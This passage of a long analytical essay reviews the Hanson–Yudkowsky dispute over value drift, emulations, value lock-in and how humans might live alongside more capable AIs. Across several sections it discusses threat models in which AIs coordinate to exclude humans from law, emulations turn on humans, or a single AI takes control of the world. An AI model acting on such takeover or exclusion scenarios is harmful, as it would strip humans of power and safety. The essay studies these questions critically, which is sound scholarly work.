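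In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson compares such norms to features that a whole species shares. One person can try a new song or tool, but can't easily try a new norm while everyone nearby keeps the old one. Better norms therefore spread mainly when whole cultures compete and some fail. Hanson argues that this now happens too rarely, because the world has fewer distinct cultures than it did centuries ago, they change faster from within, and poverty and war seldom destroy them. He thinks falling fertility is one result, and expects it to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation, after slightly more progress than 50 years would bring at past rates.

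Digital minds, which for Hanson include both emulations and other AI, could replace the missing people. But they would learn their norms from human culture and might keep drifting as we do. Hanson thinks they would face much stronger selection because people could make them faster than the economy could grow. Unless regulation prevented it, their wages would fall to subsistence, and a culture with costly habits could fail as cultures did several centuries ago. Even if a virtual world could easily prevent disease and war, as one reader suggested, poverty would be enough for selection, since a digital mind that can't pay for its hardware stops running.

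Hanson is less sure how varied the cultures of emulations would be. Cheap communication and dense cities would push them toward a single world culture, but groups might differ in how they handle the transition from humans. He sees no reason for their cultures to change from within much faster or slower than ours, relative to the speed of their economy.

*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* develops the idea into a possible remedy. Most people oppose letting markets control more of human life but seem less opposed to letting them control AI. Markets might then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. Hanson thinks people could block this if they loved AIs enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to force them to keep human values. He therefore considers suppressing separate AI cultures a neglected downside of AI safety work.

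Whether the remedy would work depends on what "adaptive" means. A reader of the second post pointed out that an AI is adaptive in a market if it makes money for its owner, which is different from helping humans survive or have children. The reader added that the obvious adaptation would be to leave humans out altogether. Hanson's proposal might produce digital cultures that last, but it would not by itself repair the human cultures that worried him.

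### Lasting competition or lasting values

Hanson's remedy assumes that competition will continue. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could allow an institution to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The methods extend Shulman's 2008 proposal. The institution could store whole minds with error correction, in many places, and wake an unchanged copy whenever it faced a difficult decision. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them debate. A majority vote among minds with slightly different histories would remove random changes in values. To prevent non-random changes, a very cautious institution could forbid the kinds of philosophical inquiry that might cause them.

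These claims are about what is feasible. To last that long, the institution would need the support of most of the world's economic and military power, enough to prevent any rival from forming. The argument doesn't contradict Hanson's, because he describes a world in which nobody has that much control.

Values might also survive without a single ruler. A group that cared about art could work as hard as its most driven rivals and save the proceeds to spend on art later. If every group could do this equally well, competition would reward patience and skill but not any particular final goal. *AGI and Lock-in* lists this among the conditions under which the world's values might settle by default.

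The art lovers would have to make sure that each new copy or redesigned successor still cared about art. Checking takes time and may rule out useful changes, so a rival who was content with any successor that did well could skip it and move faster. These disadvantages would probably be large for emulations, because humans seem to store their values across many intuitions and habits of thought, and new experience can shift any of them.

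Even if competition continues, it need not reduce every mind to a bare drive to multiply. Plankton compete for the same sunlight under very harsh conditions, yet there are still many kinds, partly because a type that becomes very common is a good target for predators and parasites. Human affection, loyalty and play also evolved under competition.

But a future could have both variety and cooperation and still be unrecognizable. Two firms can keep a contract for decades without any fondness for each other. Minds designed from scratch might cooperate in the same way, and stop as soon as it no longer benefited them. Emulations would start out wanting affection for its own sake, and this would be closely linked to the social abilities that made them useful to employers. Competition among them would probably leave friendship recognizable for longer, at least until engineers learned to separate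 those abilities from the affection.

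## The dispute with Yudkowsky over whether changed values are a loss

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect values to change if nobody controls the process. They disagree about how bad that would be and whether anyone should try to prevent it. The disagreement became explicit in December 2008, near the end of their debate on Overcoming Bias.

### Two views of what people inherit

In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson described what people inherit from the past as a large store of innovations produced by competition. These innovations are found in the design of cells and brains and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies, and they contain values as well as beliefs. Hanson expected emulations to rely much less on biology but still heavily on human minds and industry. Later, people might make other AI by moving the contents of minds into new designs, and he expected values to keep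 changing throughout.

Hanson contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's picture, in which a small team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and forever loves whatever the team told it to love. Yudkowsky said this did not describe his views "even poorly". He then asked what good thing in Hanson's future would exist even if almost nobody there valued it for its own sake. He reasoned that if few future minds want what a person wants, the future will probably contain little of it. If Hanson's answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky argued, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. He also asked Hanson for an example of a change in values, and whether he would regard any such change as a disaster.

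Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He gave the example of emulations who are "only mildly upset at death" when many recent copies of them are still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

This answers only the request for an example, and it is an easy one. A person's memories and plans are mostly lost when they die today, but when an emulation ends an hour after it was copied, the other copies still have nearly all of its memories and plans. Someone who cares about memories and plans could therefore be calm about the emulation's death without changing what they want for its own sake. A harder example would be emulations who no longer cared about their friends, and Hanson did not say whether he would mind that.

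Hanson could have given the better answer that good things can exist without anyone aiming at them. Joy and friendship evolved through natural selection, which has no aims. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires the further premise that competition among future minds would be unlikely to produce such things again.

### Securing values first

Yudkowsky listed his positions two days later in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected that, by default, the first AI able to rapidly improve itself would come from researchers with a shallow understanding of what they were building. It would change its own design haphazardly, and some of the changes might alter its values by accident. Eventually it would become smart enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, and it would then keep whatever values it had at that point forever.

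Yudkowsky concluded that programmers had to secure an AI's values before it began rewriting itself. A "Friendly AI", as he called it, could rewrite itself a billion times without changing its values. Testing alone would not show that the programmers had succeeded.

Yudkowsky insisted that the AI's programmers should not give it their own favorite causes, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. Instead, the AI would work out what humans would want if they thought their values through until they reached a stable view, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It would look for whatever had the most coherent support across the species, then replace its own code with a program based on the result. Yudkowsky himself imagined a world with better rules, in which the AI faded into the background and finally disappeared, but he said he must not program in his own opinion.

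Hanson objected that wanting an AI to follow such a procedure is still one person's wish. He said a man can love Suzy or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and both are loves. He added that many people would see an attempt to put that AI in control of the world as "an act of war against them".

Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three shares is not morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie, even though both are doing what they want. He said that by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy.

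The pie example is a good defense of what the AI would do with its power, but a weaker defense of how it would get that power, because the other people at the table have not agreed to let this person cut the pie. They would also have to trust that the programmers had carried out a very difficult procedure correctly, and Yudkowsky himself says that testing could not settle whether they had.

But Hanson's objection was narrower than it sounded. A few days later, in *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if someone handed him unlimited power, adding that doing nothing would also be a choice. Hanson compared this to a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. If he believed that someone else was about to seize the ring and that he himself would use it better, he would grab it, accepting that others might kill him to stop him. Once he had it, he would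 think very carefully and ask for advice. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans, but complained that people who overestimated the chance of a sudden takeover would neglect other important futures.

Much of the dispute about values depends on the dispute about foom, the fast jump by which one AI might outgrow everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky both think that if one AI is about to control everything, it is worth planning what it should do. If power stays spread among many minds, nobody can decide for all of them, and people need a way to live safely among minds that want other things.

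### Law instead of shared values

In 2009, Hanson described asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted weak, low-status ones without independent values. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop were willing to accept powerful robots, but they thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had missed something more important.

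Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy what they like cheaply and not fear theft or violence. Few would compare how residents answer surveys about values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about selling skills but just as much about safety. Humans among far more capable minds would be like retirees. They would need those minds to respect property and settle disputes by law, but could tolerate a wide range of values beyond that. He thought humans could prosper for a long time if the other minds used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

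Yudkowsky had raised the main difficulty the previous December, in a comment on the post *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, where Hanson argued that even entirely selfish creatures could sustain a world economy with somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky worried that AIs would cooperate too well. A selfish human can watch only a few things at once, but an AI could monitor all its investments and inspect its advisers' source code. AIs would therefore have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

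This fear has some historical support. Many past societies enforced property rights among citizens while denying them to slaves, so a group can rely on law among its own members and still exclude outsiders from it.

The objection is weaker for emulations than for other AI. In the same post, Hanson noted that AIs might go beyond emulations by revealing the insides of their minds to prove they were committed to a plan. Emulations with tangled, poorly understood brains would find this much harder. They would have to depend on courts and reputations, as people do, and those who expected to retire would have reason to fear a precedent for robbing retirees.

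Hanson's account of heritage raises another problem. He wrote in 2008 that no future society would enforce a system that gave most of its income to a few "ancients". He thought it would probably enforce more limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace, and that even a tiny fraction of such great wealth would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old system. The question is just as hard to answer for the em scenario, where humans begin the era owning much of the economy. If the majority can take away large fortunes, Hanson needs to explain why it would leave small ones alone.

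Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied to Hanson's 2009 proposal and mostly agreed with it, but for a different reason. She granted that a world economy devoted above all to pleasing people would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. But she argued that people cannot easily tell what a smarter mind wants, because they cannot predict what it would do with a given set of values. It is easier to check whether it follows a rule. Grace compared such minds to companies. It is hard to find out whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values.

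Grace was considering a future in which AI improves in steps and no single agent becomes more powerful than human society for a long time. She agreed that if one AI would soon control everything, its values were probably what mattered. Her argument also depends on someone being able to punish rule-breakers. It is a good case for law while humans still have power, but Hanson's comparison with retirement is about a time when they have very little.

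The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, an essay series somewhat sympathetic to Hanson's criticisms. He thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs once they held most of the hard power. In his view, having many AIs with different values would not be enough to protect humans, because the AIs might reach a good bargain with one another and leave out humans, who would have nothing to offer.

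One of Carlsmith's readers answered that AIs might never form a single side. Smart people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because being smart gives them few interests in common. This is a good reason to doubt that all AIs would go to war against all humans. It is less reassuring if no AI is hostile to humans but none has much reason to defend them.

### Conflict with human-like emulations

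Emulations would inherit human hostility as well as human sympathy. In another post on Econlib, Caplan argues that biological humans would remain in charge if artificial minds were psychologically like robots. If the minds were like people, he expects them to do terrible things to the first generation of humans they met. The emulations would greatly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Within a few of their own generations, emulations would also have their own identity and social networks, and Caplan thinks genocide would then be plausible.

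His argument depends partly on speed. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through a 25-year generation in about nine days, so about forty generations pass in a calendar year. If each generation had, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of starting a war against humans, the risk would be about 33 percent over one calendar year and about 55 percent over two.

These figures depend heavily on how long a generation lasts. Emulations might work for a century or more before retiring, and with hundred-year generations the same 1 percent adds up to only about 10 percent in a year. The risk might also fall as the two sides got used to an arrangement that worked, although Caplan expects it to rise.

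Caplan's point is uncomfortable for anyone who prefers emulations because they would preserve human traits for longer. Loyalty to one's own group is one of the most recognizable of those traits and a large part of why people fight. Employers who copied only docile people might make retired humans safer, but the emulations would be less like humanity as a whole.

### The 2025 exchange

Hanson had meanwhile generalized his side of the dispute. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he wrote that their concerns about AI depended little on how artificial our descendants would be. One reply pointed out that programmers who build an AI have to get the intended values into it somehow, which people who make an emulation by copying a brain do not have to do. Another reader added that past generations had differed from their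 ancestors in values but had not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate them.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson summarizes their case, it is hard to predict what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it evolved or was trained. An observer of early humans could hardly have guessed that their descendants would enjoy ice cream or use contraception. Developers therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and most of the goals those AIs might have would lead them to kill us. Few possible minds feel joy, so the AIs probably wouldn't feel any.

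Hanson (2025) replies in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that this reasoning would condemn any descendants who changed through selection or something like training. He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". Nobody can predict what the big group will want, so by the same argument it will kill the small one, and neither group will be happy anyway.

Hanson considers the objection that AI is different because it changes faster. He replies that human culture also changes values quickly, and that the pace should be measured in the time the minds involved experience, not clock time. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about what AIs will later want, and that all human influence must come at the start. People might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behavior they like.

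The closest thing to a reply from Yudkowsky's side is in the comments on the post, from someone Hanson addressed as an author of the book. This person wrote that valuable things will survive "by the will of fun-loving sentients to make other fun-loving sentients". The commenter argued by analogy that most ways of banging iron together do not produce an engine, and that a knowledgeable engineer can improve an engine but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it.

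Hanson asked whether it was really easier to make knowledgeable changes in other descendants than in AI. The question is fair, since he thinks people planned very little of the change in human values so far. However, unplanned cultural change has always worked on human brains, which limit what it can do. Emulations would begin with those brains and so start out fun-loving, but employers would then choose which of them to copy based on their output.

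Readers also disagreed about how predictable evolved wants are. When someone reposted the essay in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued under Hanson's text that a taste for ice cream was predictable. He reasoned that evolution gives animals detectors for useful things, that these detectors check only a few features, and that a new food with those features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. Lieder's explanation suggests that developers could foresee some of the ways training will go wrong, but Grunewald's examples are a good reason not to expect them to foresee every one.

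Another reader observed that distant descendants cannot kill anyone alive today, whereas an AI built soon could. Hanson's argument is much stronger about the long-run loss of values than about this danger, because a person can object to being killed without any theory of which future minds would have worthwhile lives.

### Changes that people might endorse

Hanson often reminds people that they are glad their ancestors did not fix values for all time. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, since nearly any mind, even one devoted to maximizing suffering, would be glad that nobody arranged for a different mind to exist instead. He asks instead whether the ancient Greeks would approve of our values if they understood them fully and thought them over. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could explain to him why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, preventing its abolition would have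 been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily accept this defense of past change, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with it. But if the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, we should expect to feel the same about our own descendants. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about how ancient people would judge modern values. Mowshowitz thought most of them would get over the shock and endorse most modern attitudes. Hanson listed changes they might never accept, including that people no longer worship their gods, honor their family lines or defer to their elders. Mowshowitz replied that many of those customs had served practical purposes, and that a worshipper of Apollo might not mind stopping once the purpose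 was gone. There is little evidence for either view, since we can't ask the ancient Greeks.

People may not know what they would endorse, either. In a conversation with Grace that Lantz also paraphrases, Hanson pointed out that someone might accept the loss of a favorite song if hip hop survived, the loss of hip hop if music survived, or even the loss of music if people still enjoyed something similarly complex and skillful. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. That is a real difficulty, but some changes can still clearly go too far even if the boundary is vague. Grace's example was a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger.

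Carlsmith gives Hanson more support against Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith replies that humans also differ from one another in their values. Some of his friends would accept a future in which people repeat one perfect experience forever, an outcome Yudkowsky considers worthless. If every small difference in values made the future nearly worthless, hardly anyone could trust another person, or even their own later self, with the universe. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a far better future than that, but he takes the problem as a reason to care about the balance of power as well as values.

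Waiting might help people judge which changes in values they would endorse. Hanson told Grace that delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run, and he fears a civilization so afraid of change that it never leaves the solar system. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* replied that, with a billion years available, it is worth spending more than the next ten learning to judge value drift before allowing much of it. An em economy would leave little calendar time for this, though emulations would have thousands of subjective years.

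Changes in the em world that look the same from outside can also get different answers to Carlsmith's question. Suppose nearly all emulations are calm about the deletion of short-lived copies. They may have thought about it and changed their minds, and the people they were scanned from would agree after hearing their reasons. Or employers may have stopped copying everyone who objected. In that case nobody was persuaded, and the objectors would have no reason to regard the new attitude as an improvement on their own.
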